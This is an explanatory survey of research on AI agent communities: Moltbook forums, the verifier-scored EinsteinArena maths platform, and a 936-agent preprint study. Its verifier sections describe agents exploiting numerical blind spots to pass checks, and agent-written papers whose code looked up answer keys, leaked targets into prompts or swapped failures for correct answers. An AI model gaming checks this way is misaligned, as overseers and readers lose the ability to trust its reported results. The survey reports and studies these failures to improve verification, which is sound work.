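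The 91% applies only to repairs, so the detection of challenges is a bigger worry. The list of challenge phrases included "stop" and "rule", and the paper's own example of an unanswered challenge on Moltbook contains the advice "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules". The agent seems to be elaborating on the previous comment, which would leave its author nothing to repair. False alarms like this are probably more common on Moltbook, because its agents rarely disagree. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a classifier trained on human debates and found conflict in 0.01% of the links between comments and what they answered, and no argumentative connection in 64.6%.

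Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most ambiguous phrases. This cut the number of Moltbook challenges from 1,006 to 231, and authors returned after 1.5% of them, compared with 44.5% on Reddit. So false alarms don't explain why authors stay away, though 231 cases are too few to say much about repairs.

The low return rate almost entirely explains the lack of repairs. At 1.2%, about 12 authors came back. On Reddit the program found roughly one direct repair for every 16 returns, so we would expect less than one from 12 returns. We therefore can't tell from this study whether an agent that does come back is less likely than a person to correct itself.

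Most of the roughly 40-point gap between the platforms exists because Reddit users return to their threads far more often than Moltbook agents do, whatever the reply contains. For each challenge on Reddit, Zhang and colleagues picked an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread. Authors returned after 43.5% of the challenges and 37.4% of the ordinary replies. This suggests that being challenged does draw people back, but it accounts for only about six percentage points.

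### Why the authors don't come back

The models may be bad at taking criticism, or the agents may never see it. Zhang and colleagues tested the second explanation in a small experiment. They wrote five claims with a challenge to each, and gave a Claude model ten personas that differed in traits such as deference, confidence and brevity. The model responded to each of the 50 combinations of claim and persona twice, once when it could read the challenge and once when it was told only that another user had replied.

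When the challenge was visible, 48–52% of the responses contained repair language, depending on how strict the list of phrases was, compared with 6–8% when it was hidden. Some difference was inevitable, since the model can't answer an objection it hasn't read. The rate of about half is more useful because it shows that this model often concedes or clarifies when it has the chance. It doesn't show good judgement, because "you're right" counts as a repair even when the challenger is wrong. The experiment also used only one family of models and required a response every time, whereas an agent on the forum can ignore a challenge.

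Many challenges on Moltbook probably did go unseen. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and found that, until about 1 March, the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. In the first 40 days, 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. Zhang and colleagues' data end on 17 February, when the forum was three weeks old and agents still had no instruction to check for replies.

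The redesigned checklist of 1 March made replying to activity on their own posts the agents' first priority. Over the next four days, authors took part in 12.7% of their own threads, compared with 13.1% before, which suggests that the old instructions were not the whole problem. The redesign also told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, so agents do seem to respond quickly to some instructions.

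Four days may be too short to show a change in replies. Many authors had also already left, and a checklist can't bring back agents that no longer run it. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for at least two days when the 40 days ended.

Later data show more nesting, at least in the larger discussions. Among discussions with 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% were completely flat, and the typical one had three levels of replies. Discussions with more comments were wider but hardly any deeper. These figures don't show whether the nested replies answer objections, so the challenge study is worth repeating on the forum as it now runs.

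### Do the agents influence each other?

An agent might learn from a discussion without replying in it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments made up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts have similar numbers. They could then measure whether an agent's posts moved towards or away from something over time.

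Li, Li and Zhou first tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive windows of, for example, ten, and found the 30% of posts in each window with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. If an agent learned from votes, its posts in the next window would be more like the best-scoring posts and less like the worst-scoring ones. The researchers then shuffled the scores and measured again to see what chance alone would produce. The real and shuffled results were almost identical.

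They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. On average, its later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones. The result was about the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on.

Finally, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those had comments that named a user or post, and only one received valid recommendations. The agents seemed to have no shared memory of who or what had mattered on the forum.

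These are fairly strong signs that discussion on Moltbook did not change the topics agents post about. They are weaker evidence about what agents know, because an agent that discovers it was wrong about a software bug can keep posting about software, and the numbers would barely change. The votes also carried so little information that it may have been sensible for agents to ignore them. The comparisons include only agents with long posting histories. Over 12 days, this favours prolific accounts, including automated ones that may never read anything.

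Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 communities over a longer period, the 100 days to 6 May, and reached a compatible result. The vocabularies of different communities grew further apart, with the average difference rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to about 0.7. Newcomers tended to join communities they already resembled, and those that fitted in stayed longer. Agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike, which suggests that the groups were not developing their own ways of speaking.

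This matters for anyone who treats a community's consensus as evidence. The prevailing view in a submolt can change because different agents have arrived, without any agent changing its mind. The consensus would then not meet Longino's condition that it should come from argument, even if nobody had used power to shut others out.

De Marzo and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook collectively behave much as people do online. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract little, and a few communities hold most of the activity. A ten-hour-old post gains comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, close to what other researchers found on Twitter. The clearest difference is in upvotes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many.

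De Marzo and colleagues attribute these patterns to agents following majorities and gathering around popular content. This is compatible with the lack of influence that Li, Li and Zhou found, because an agent can follow the crowd in choosing where to comment and then write what it would have written anyway. A feed that ranks posts by score encourages this by showing every visitor the same popular posts. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that in the forum's first days a few agents attracted much of the interaction and few pairs of agents answered each other. Human-like statistics are therefore poor evidence that agents are weighing each other's claims.

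Agents that ignore good arguments may also ignore bad ones. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for messages that urge readers to pass them on. After removing a large spam campaign, the study used a keyword filter and a language model to narrow about 700,000 posts to roughly 2,000 candidates, by about 400 authors. In each apparent outbreak, one or a few agents had written most of the copies, and other agents had reposted very little. The search could find only messages that spread by fairly explicit wording, so it would have missed a false belief that agents restated in their own words.

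### Sharing skills

The most encouraging evidence comes from posts about how to do things. Chen and colleagues analysed 28,683 posts from 28 January to 9 February, after removing automated spam, which was 58% of what they had collected. Posts with titles about building, setting up or using something received an average of 181 comments, compared with 44 for posts about concepts. One agent's account of a skill that turns emails into podcasts received 74,000 comments, and a warning about a software supply-chain attack received 104,000. These averages depend heavily on a few huge threads, and comment counts on Moltbook include a lot of spam.

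Chen and colleagues therefore also read 138 comments from five threads, with two people classifying each one:

- 22% affirmed the post.
- 18% extended its idea.
- 12% described applying it, for example by saving it to the agent's own notes.
- 8% asked a question.
- 5% objected to bad behaviour such as spam.
- 19% were spam.

In one exchange, an agent explained that smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) can be thought of as databases with permissions. Another replied that it treated outside services the same way in its own work on automated businesses. The reply is relevant and adds to the first comment, which shows that some threads are much better than the forum-wide averages suggest. The sample favours such threads, since the researchers chose two popular tutorials and read only the first 25 to 30 comments on each.

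*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) followed several agent communities for a month and reports that agents passed on skills, security practices, ways of organising memory and reusable workflows. Skills are promising to share on a forum without checks because their users do some of the checking. A skill is a file that another agent can install, and if it doesn't work, the agent or its owner may well notice. This works less well for a security weakness hidden in the file, or for a claim about history or medicine, which an agent may use without ever learning that it is false.

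Chen and colleagues also found that agents made 11.4 statements for every question they asked, whereas on human forums for learning, questions usually outnumber statements. Voters slightly favored questions, so a hostile audience doesn't seem to explain the shortage. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents ask so few because developers train models to give confident, informative answers, which leaves agents with little practice at saying what they don't know.

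Chen and colleagues stress that it is still unknown whether any agent became more capable. Their evidence is what agents wrote, and an agent can easily promise to save a lesson without doing so. Researchers also disagree about whether the agents could remember a lesson. Chen and colleagues describe memory files that persist between sessions, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no lasting memory. An owner could test whether an agent improved by giving it the same tasks with and without a skill it picked up on the forum.

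## What have agents discovered where a program checks every answer?

Like Moltbook, EinsteinArena has discussion boards and is open to agents with many owners, but a verifier scores every answer they submit. The company Together AI and Stanford researchers launched it on 19 March 2026. Its creators report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) that by May its agents had found solutions to 11 open mathematical problems that were better than any earlier solution by people or AI systems.

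A verifier can show that an answer is good, but not that it is new or that agents found it because they could read each other's work. The evidence on those two points is weaker.

### How the platform works

An owner gives the agent a text file of instructions, and the agent then goes through these steps:

1. It registers by solving a small puzzle. The server sends a random value and a difficulty k, and the agent must find a number that, combined with the value and put through a standard scrambling function (SHA-256), gives an output starting with k zero bits. The only known way is to try about 2ᵏ numbers. This costs little for one account and a lot for thousands, which deters spam.
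2. It picks a problem and downloads the description, the verifier's code and the best solutions so far.
3. It searches on its owner's computer, where it can run the verifier as often as it likes.
4. It submits a solution. The server runs the same code in an isolated environment and returns a score.
5. If the score is the agent's best so far, it appears on a public leaderboard. To take first place, a solution must beat the current leader by a minimum amount, which differs between problems, so that rounding differences don't change the ranking.
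6. It can ask questions or describe its methods on the problem's discussion board. A moderation model screens the posts, but no program checks whether they are true.

A person could solve the puzzle with a short script, so it can't really make entrants prove they are AI agents, although James Zou, one of the creators, said it does in a recorded conference talk, AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026). The platform also doesn't ask who runs an agent, so outsiders can't tell how many independent owners took part. This matters less than it would on Moltbook, because a thousand accounts can't vote a bad solution to the top.

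The database keeps each agent's successive best solutions but not its rejected or lower-scoring ones. Failed attempts are therefore recorded only if an agent describes them on a board, and those descriptions, unlike the solutions in the database, are not checked.

### Eleven records

Most of the problems ask for an arrangement of points or a function with the highest or lowest possible score.

| Problem | Goal | Earlier best | EinsteinArena best |
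|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.4556 | 1.4523 |
| Flat polynomials, degree 69 | Lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889230 |
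| Prime number theorem | Higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |
| Tammes problem, 50 points on a sphere | Higher | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 |
| Edges versus triangles | Higher | −0.71249 | −0.71171 |

On four other problems, agents had not beaten the earlier best by May.

The gains vary widely. The kissing number record rose by 2%, while the circle and Tammes records improved only in the seventh decimal place. A gain that small may come from refining the coordinates of a known arrangement.

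The earlier bests in the table may also not be the best known results, because a verifier doesn't search the literature. In the prime number theorem problem, the goal is to get as close as possible to the theorem's exact value of 1 using a certain elementary method. Bianchi and colleagues give this problem as an example where people already had substantially better solutions. The 0.92129 in the table, from Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve, therefore can't have been the best known result, and the apparent jump of 8% overstates what the agents added.

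The second autocorrelation record has a similar problem. Together AI's repository of records, *EinsteinArena new SOTA*, mentions that a system called ImprovEvolve had reported 0.96258 without publishing its solution. The agents' best score, 0.962643 before rounding, still beats that, but by about 0.00006 instead of the 0.0016 the table suggests.

Even the total of 11 is not fully settled, because two lists of the records differ. Together AI's announcement of 13 April, *EinsteinArena* (2026), also lists 11 records, but only nine of them are in the table. The other two are a problem about packing hexagons and one about points in a convex region. The announcement leaves out the Erdős and second autocorrelation problems, which are in the table.

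### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve found one with 593 in 2025. The record could probably still be improved a lot. In *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Ganzhinov called the bound "still quite weak" and said he believed it could go well beyond 600.

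An arrangement is either valid or invalid, which gives a searching agent no sign of whether it is getting closer. EinsteinArena therefore fixed the number of spheres at 594 and scored the total overlap. If the spheres have radius 1, every outer centre is at distance 2 from the middle, and two outer spheres overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart. The score is

C = Σ max(0, 2 − ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖)

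where cᵢ is the centre of sphere i and the sum runs over all 176,121 pairs. A score of exactly zero proves that 594 spheres fit.

An agent called Gradient reached a total overlap of 0.156, and for some time several agents, including one called CHRONOS, made only small improvements to that arrangement. On 8 April another agent, alpha_omega_agents, submitted a quite different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Other agents took it up at once, and the overlap soon fell to about 10⁻¹⁰. (The announcement gives 10⁻¹³.)

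At this point an agent called KawaiiCorgi changed the objective. Two spheres touch when the inner product of their centres, cᵢ·cⱼ, is exactly 2, and overlap when it is larger. KawaiiCorgi minimised

Σ (cᵢ·cⱼ − 2)²

presumably over the pairs that ought to touch, since most pairs are further apart. It then used a linear approximation. If the centres move by small amounts dᵢ and dⱼ, their inner product becomes roughly

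cᵢ·cⱼ + cᵢ·dⱼ + cⱼ·dᵢ

which leaves out only the tiny term dᵢ·dⱼ. Finding the best movements is now a linear least-squares problem, which a standard algorithm called LSQR can solve even with 6,534 coordinates to adjust. The agent can move the spheres and repeat the calculation. Near an exact solution, methods like this roughly double the number of correct digits each time, which probably explains how the overlap fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

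An arrangement with an overlap of even 10⁻⁵⁰ is invalid, and there may be no valid arrangement nearby. But KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It rounded those values to whole numbers, for instance 1.9999… to 2, and the overlap became zero. Since a computer can check whole numbers exactly, this proved that 594 spheres fit.

The agents on the open platform raised the record by one. Bianchi and colleagues then directed their own agents to extend the result, and these added the other ten spheres. The announcement and Zou's talk both credit the 604 spheres to collaboration on the platform, without distinguishing between the two stages. The later agents did depend on the earlier agents' findings, since the new objective and the snapping step took them to 600 fairly easily.

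To get past 600, they compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that all of them shared 496 centres. Sixteen of these have ±2 in one of the first eight coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The other 480 have ±1 in four coordinates, with 30 choices of the four coordinates and 16 patterns of signs for each. The agents kept these and added 108 new centres:

- 96 have ±1 in two of the first eight coordinates and a piece of length √2 in the last three.
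- 12 lie entirely in the last three coordinates.

The new pieces fit because they point along three tilted, perpendicular directions, (2, 1, 2)/3, (2, −2, −1)/3 and (1, 2, −2)/3, instead of along the coordinate axes. Each of the 96 new centres has at most one of the first eight coordinates in common with any old centre that has ±1 in one of the last three coordinates. Their inner product is therefore at most 1 + √2 × 2/3, or about 1.94, just below the limit of 2. If the new pieces pointed along the axes, the inner product could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap.

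A reader can check the whole arrangement in this way, without trusting the platform. Specialists have accepted it too. The current table in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) gives a lower bound of 604 for dimension 11, citing the EinsteinArena paper, and an upper bound of 868. EinsteinArena's verifier can't reduce the upper bound, because an arrangement shows only that a given number of spheres fits. Showing that 605 spheres don't fit would take a proof, which a program can check if somebody writes it in a formal language.

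### When the verifier needs repair

The race to 594 also revealed a fault in the verifier. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If the distance between two centres falls short of 2 by only 10⁻³⁰, the computer rounds it to exactly 2, so an invalid arrangement can get a perfect score of zero. As the agents' overlaps shrank, the verifier could no longer tell invalid arrangements with tiny overlaps from valid ones. Together AI rewrote the verifier overnight while agents were still submitting.

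The kissing verifier now calculates with 80 digits, which makes the blind spot smaller, but an overlap of 10⁻⁹⁰ would still disappear. The platform removes the blind spot by using exact arithmetic when a submission consists of whole numbers, which is why the snapping step mattered so much.

Bianchi and colleagues say they often had to strengthen their verifiers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow, because agents optimise aggressively for the score. Publishing a verifier's code makes its faults easier to find and lets anyone rerun an improved version on old solutions. It also lets an agent search for invalid answers that the verifier will accept, possibly without realising they are invalid.

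Some of the other verifiers test a sample instead of the full mathematical condition. Whether this matters depends on the problem. For flat polynomials, an agent chooses 70 coefficients, each 1 or −1, to make the polynomial's largest absolute value on the unit circle as small as possible. The verifier estimates that maximum from a million points on the circle. A polynomial of degree 69 can't rise much between points that close together, so the estimate is too low by less than one part in ten million. Sampling error therefore can't explain the 4% improvement in the record.

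The result on the prime number theorem problem calls for caution, unlike the 604-sphere arrangement. A solution is valid only if a certain sum never exceeds 1 for any x, however large. The verifier tests ten million random values of x below a cutoff, so it would miss a violation above it. The score of 0.99490 may well be correct, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

### Did exchange cause the gains?

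There is good evidence that agents borrowed from each other. Bianchi and colleagues described each kissing-number submission by 140 numbers, such as how the angles between spheres are distributed. They linked it to the most similar earlier submission, provided that the two were similar enough. They measured similarity as

s = exp(−d/m)

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and m is the median distance over all pairs. For different agents, s had to be at least 0.48, which only requires d to be less than 73% of the median. Bianchi and colleagues chose this fairly loose threshold by hand, and two agents could meet it by starting from the same published solution.

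The geometry is more convincing evidence than the threshold that later submissions built on alpha_omega_agents' jump. After the jump, submissions by CHRONOS, KawaiiCorgi and alpha_omega_agents itself kept the same 17,088 pairs of spheres touching or nearly touching. Independent searches would be unlikely to find the same set.

It is less clear that the agents needed to borrow from each other. The breakthrough came when one agent, alpha_omega_agents, left the arrangement that the others were refining. This resembles Hong and Page's relay, where a searcher that takes different steps helps a stuck group make progress. But alpha_omega_agents might have found its arrangement alone, and with more time it might have finished refining it too.

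Zou said in the talk that no single agent could solve the problem. AI Engineer noted in its written summary of the talk that Zou gave no controlled comparison separating the effect of collaboration from that of the total computing effort. Such a comparison would require giving the same agents the same computing budget and hiding the other agents' solutions from half of them.

The Erdős problem partly tests whether exchange between agents helps, and the result was unfavourable. The task is to design a function on an interval so that its worst overlap with shifted copies of its complement is as small as possible. Together AI reported in April that its internal agents held the record of 0.380871. More than ten agents on the platform had submitted 22 different constructions and opened 37 discussion threads, but none had beaten it. The best score was the same in May. So at least one of the 11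 records came from the organisers' own agents. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that SimpleTES, an AI system outside the platform, then reached 0.380868.

The second autocorrelation problem is a better example of agents building on each other's work. Each agent submits a function made of many flat steps and tries to maximise A/B, a ratio that measures how evenly the function overlaps with itself. Several agents improved their scores with Dinkelbach's method, which maximises A − λB, sets λ to the ratio just achieved, and repeats until the ratio stops rising.

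The first solutions, from AlphaEvolve and another earlier system, had 50,000 steps. Together AI's agent doubled the number of steps, and four more agents refined the result, with JSAgent reaching 0.962214. ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643, so the last gain came partly from a finer calculation that required more computing. Together AI says the student who ran ClaudeExplorer gave it advice, while Claude wrote the code.

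The boards may have contributed in ways that the scores don't measure, though nobody has compared agents that could read the boards with agents that could only download solutions. By a keyword count, 34% of the posts about the kissing number mainly discussed hidden structure in the solutions, such as symmetry or coordinates close to whole numbers, and KawaiiCorgi's last step used this kind of structure. In one exchange, an agent asked whether others had tried a certain family of methods and got an account of what they had found. Agents on Moltbook rarely gave each other such useful answers.

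Other progress on kissing numbers suggests that access to earlier solutions may be enough for agents to improve on them. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55, found with Qiushi Engine, a multi-agent system run by a single team at Zhejiang University. The team supplied proofs and data files that other people's programs can check. In 25 dimensions, the system started from an arrangement of 197,579 spheres in someone else's public repository and rearranged part of it to fit one more. Agents on EinsteinArena borrowed solutions in the same way, but they also had a forum and a leaderboard.

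In a controlled experiment, *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that four agents with a shared memory reached solutions that a single agent missed even with four times the computing budget. This shows that sharing can help, but the agents worked in one coordinated run, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an open platform adds.

### Agents that share papers

Before these platforms opened, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor tested what happens when agents can read earlier reports. Their AgentRxiv (2025) is a preprint server for automated laboratories, each a small team of agents. The laboratories looked for prompting techniques that would raise a language model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with an answer key that served as the verifier.

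The model scored 70.2% without any new technique. A laboratory that could read its own earlier reports raised the score to 78.2%, but without access to those reports, scores levelled off at about 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their reports reached a best score of 79.8%.

The first comparison is fairly good evidence that keeping a record helps, though the difference is only about 20 problems. It concerns memory, not exchange, because the laboratory was reading its own work. Exchange between laboratories added another 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The best score from many attempts on the same 500 problems also overstates real performance, though this affects every group.

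The Station combines a record of this kind with a small community of agents. Chung and Du (2025) introduced it in *The Station* as an open world for scientific discovery, meaning that agents choose what to do and no central coordinator assigns tasks. One team runs all the agents, so the Station is not an open exchange.

The Station typically has six agents, and at each time step, or tick, every agent receives observations from the environment and responds. Agents can run experiments, talk to each other, publish papers inside the Station and build on each other's papers. According to Yang and colleagues, agents in the Station later produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions, along with theorems about their structure. The theorems help to explain why the arrangements work, which goes beyond what a score rewards, but a verifier that measures overlap can't check them.

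Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, then tested the Station on questions that have no score. They chose three recent conference papers on how neural networks work and gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental setup, but not its findings or internet access. Each run had three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and one GPT agent, and lasted 300 ticks.

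For this experiment, Du and Chung added a supervisor agent that made the other agents commit to a research direction for a minimum time. They also added regular pauses in which each agent reassessed its work. At the end, another agent combined the agents' findings into a report of about 8,000 words. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into about ten parts before the runs, and a GPT-5.5 grader counted how many of those parts the report stated with evidence. Experts who graded the reports without knowing their source largely agreed with the GPT-5.5 grader.

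The Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of a third system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. Some of the original papers may have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used all or one of the same models, so memory alone can't explain the gap.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exchange either. The Station mixed models from three companies, while each rival system used one. Du and Chung gave all the systems the same total experiment time, but the Station may have used more computing to run its models. On the task where they removed both the supervisor and the pauses, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the rivals' 6–19%. Most of the advantage on that task therefore came from something other than these two features, possibly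 from letting agents pursue and publish their own ideas.

The agents were better at finding patterns than at explaining them. In one task they studied a program that had learned to solve a box-pushing game, and they found signs that it made internal plans but missed the original paper's finding that it plans both forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal. Du and Chung also report that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting. The 62.7% measures only recall. Other claims in the reports neither raised nor lowered it, so the reports' precision is unknown.

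## How good is agents' research when no program can judge it?

Most research questions have answers that no program can check. A program can confirm that 604 spheres fit around another one, but it can't determine whether an experiment was fair or whether the result supports the conclusion. The largest test of how agents handle such questions ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026, when 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted 936 studies on a shared preprint server.

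The agents reported their numbers accurately, and running the code exposed many mistakes in their papers. They were much less reliable when they judged papers by reading them, and they often misinterpreted results. Their research was also less original than human work, though it is hard to say by how much.

### The twelve-week study

The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers, led the study with researchers at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions. The study started with one laboratory and grew to five and then to 35 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). One of the study's leaders, Samuel Schmidgall, had earlier helped build AgentRxiv, the much smaller preprint server described in Schmidgall and Moor (2025).

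A laboratory here means a group of people running agents on their own hardware. Some had only a laptop and others had clusters of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The people set budgets and broad topics, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. Their subjects included machine learning, solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to בליזובסקי's *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

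Each study came with runnable code, raw data and a ledger linking the reported numbers to their output files. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

With 35 owners and many kinds of hardware, this was much closer to an open exchange than the Station was. The models were less varied, since about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude.

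### Corrections and audits

Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total. Many did so within hours of posting a headline result. Moltbook's authors almost never went back to correct a claim, but the two situations are not quite comparable. Moltbook's authors were responding to other agents' objections, if they saw them at all, while the laboratory's agents could use their own data to find mistakes without waiting for a critic.

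It is also hard to say whether 32 corrections is a lot, because nobody knows how many claims needed correcting. The figure comes from one laboratory, which was unusually careful.

The agents were willing to report failures. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all the studies. Maier writes that once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Human scientists have tried for decades to get journals to treat the two alike, with limited success.

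The numbers in the papers were mostly accurate too. The researchers traced 23,811 reported statistics to fields in the raw data, and 93.8% matched the saved output exactly. The rest differed mainly because of rounding, scaling or a change of sign, and the researchers found no invented values. In separate audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

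These audits can catch an agent that makes up a number or copies one wrongly, but not one that runs the wrong experiment and reports the output faithfully. As 机器之心 points out, a match between the reported numbers and the output doesn't guarantee that the code does what the paper describes or that the design rules out other explanations.

### A journal run by agents

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. The referees judged papers by reading them and did not run the code.

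The journal's most revealing moment came when it ran out of credit and the panel of referees stopped working. The agent editor passed the time by reading the code of three papers in the queue. Within 15 minutes it had found in each a gap between what the code did and what the paper claimed:

- One paper's verifier looked up the answer key.
- Another paper's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
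- A third paper's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor posted a warning. A hundred seconds later, another agent had audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. (Both percentages fit a test of 48 cases, with 44 and 31 correct answers, so the experiment was probably small.)

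A referee who saw only the paper would not be able to see any of these faults. The journal's organisers then measured how much referees miss, using 16 drafts with a known flaw and a corrected version of each that disclosed the limitation. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones.

An editor learns almost nothing from such an objection. If half of the papers submitted to a journal are broken, then 11/21, or 52%, of the papers that draw the objection are broken. The agent editor concluded that referees who see only the text "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

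In partial defence of the referees, their objection to the corrected papers wasn't exactly false, since admitting a weakness doesn't remove it. Human referees might do no better on this test, and their decisions are known to be erratic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about one decision in four, and a second review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

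But the agents' trouble with reading seems to go beyond ordinary disagreement. The alphaXiv study also tested 21 configurations of models as text-only judges, and all 21 failed a sanity check against text whose words had been scrambled. A judge that can't reliably tell a paper from a jumble of its words is presumably responding more to vocabulary and style than to the argument.

### What happened when someone ran the criticisms

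A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms, covering 43 papers, into scripts and ran them on the authors' deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

The referees' reading was useful, although this result is often described as showing that running the code works better than reading the paper. The referees raised the criticisms, and the ones they called major proved fatal about two and a half times as often as the ones they called minor. Running the code showed which major criticisms were fatal, which the referees couldn't tell from reading. An editor who had rejected a paper for every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time.

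The result is probably still consistent with the audits, even though they reproduced every claim they tested, because audits and criticisms test different things. Auditors check whether the saved output gives the number in the paper, while critics usually check whether the conclusion holds under a different analysis, for example after removing leaked answers or adding a fairer comparison.

The 43 papers received 101 fatal criticisms, more than two each on average, so several must have targeted the same conclusion, and the 77 is not a count of bad papers. The papers were also journal submissions, which may have been better or worse than the other studies on the server. A script can also be wrong, because whoever writes it decides which analysis is fair, and no verifier makes that judgement.

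Still, if even half of the 43 headline conclusions were overturned, the precision of the server's record would be poor without this kind of checking. Estimating that precision properly would require applying the same sort of criticism to each study in a random sample of all 936.

### Results that found nothing

The agents readily reported negative results but often misinterpreted them. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed.

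Concluding that an effect doesn't exist because a small experiment didn't find it is a basic statistical error, since small experiments often miss real effects. Suppose a new training method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests each version on 100 problems. The difference will be statistically significant by the usual standard only about 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, an agent that writes "the method has no effect" will be wrong, even though its code, data and numbers are all correct. It should instead report the range of effects consistent with the data.

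If the 552 abstracts all belong to the 936 studies, about 40% of the studies on the server make this mistake in their abstract. This matters for a shared record because a later agent may read only the abstract before deciding that an idea is a dead end. In some of these cases there will indeed be no effect, so 40% is not an error rate, but a reader can't tell which cases those are.

Agents also misinterpreted their results in other ways. Some plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a model provider returns when it receives too many requests, and described the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Referees at the agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions, but that figure may be too high because they also objected freely to corrected papers.

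### Rigour and novelty

The researchers matched 202 agent papers with 202 human preprints from the same months and removed the names. Two Gemini models then rated the full text of each paper on a 10-point scale.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
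| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. But the agents' whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human ones, though the difference was not significant.

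The finding is still encouraging, because other laboratories could copy the procedure. But results from one laboratory can't show that the procedure was the cause, since its people, topics and instructions may also have differed.

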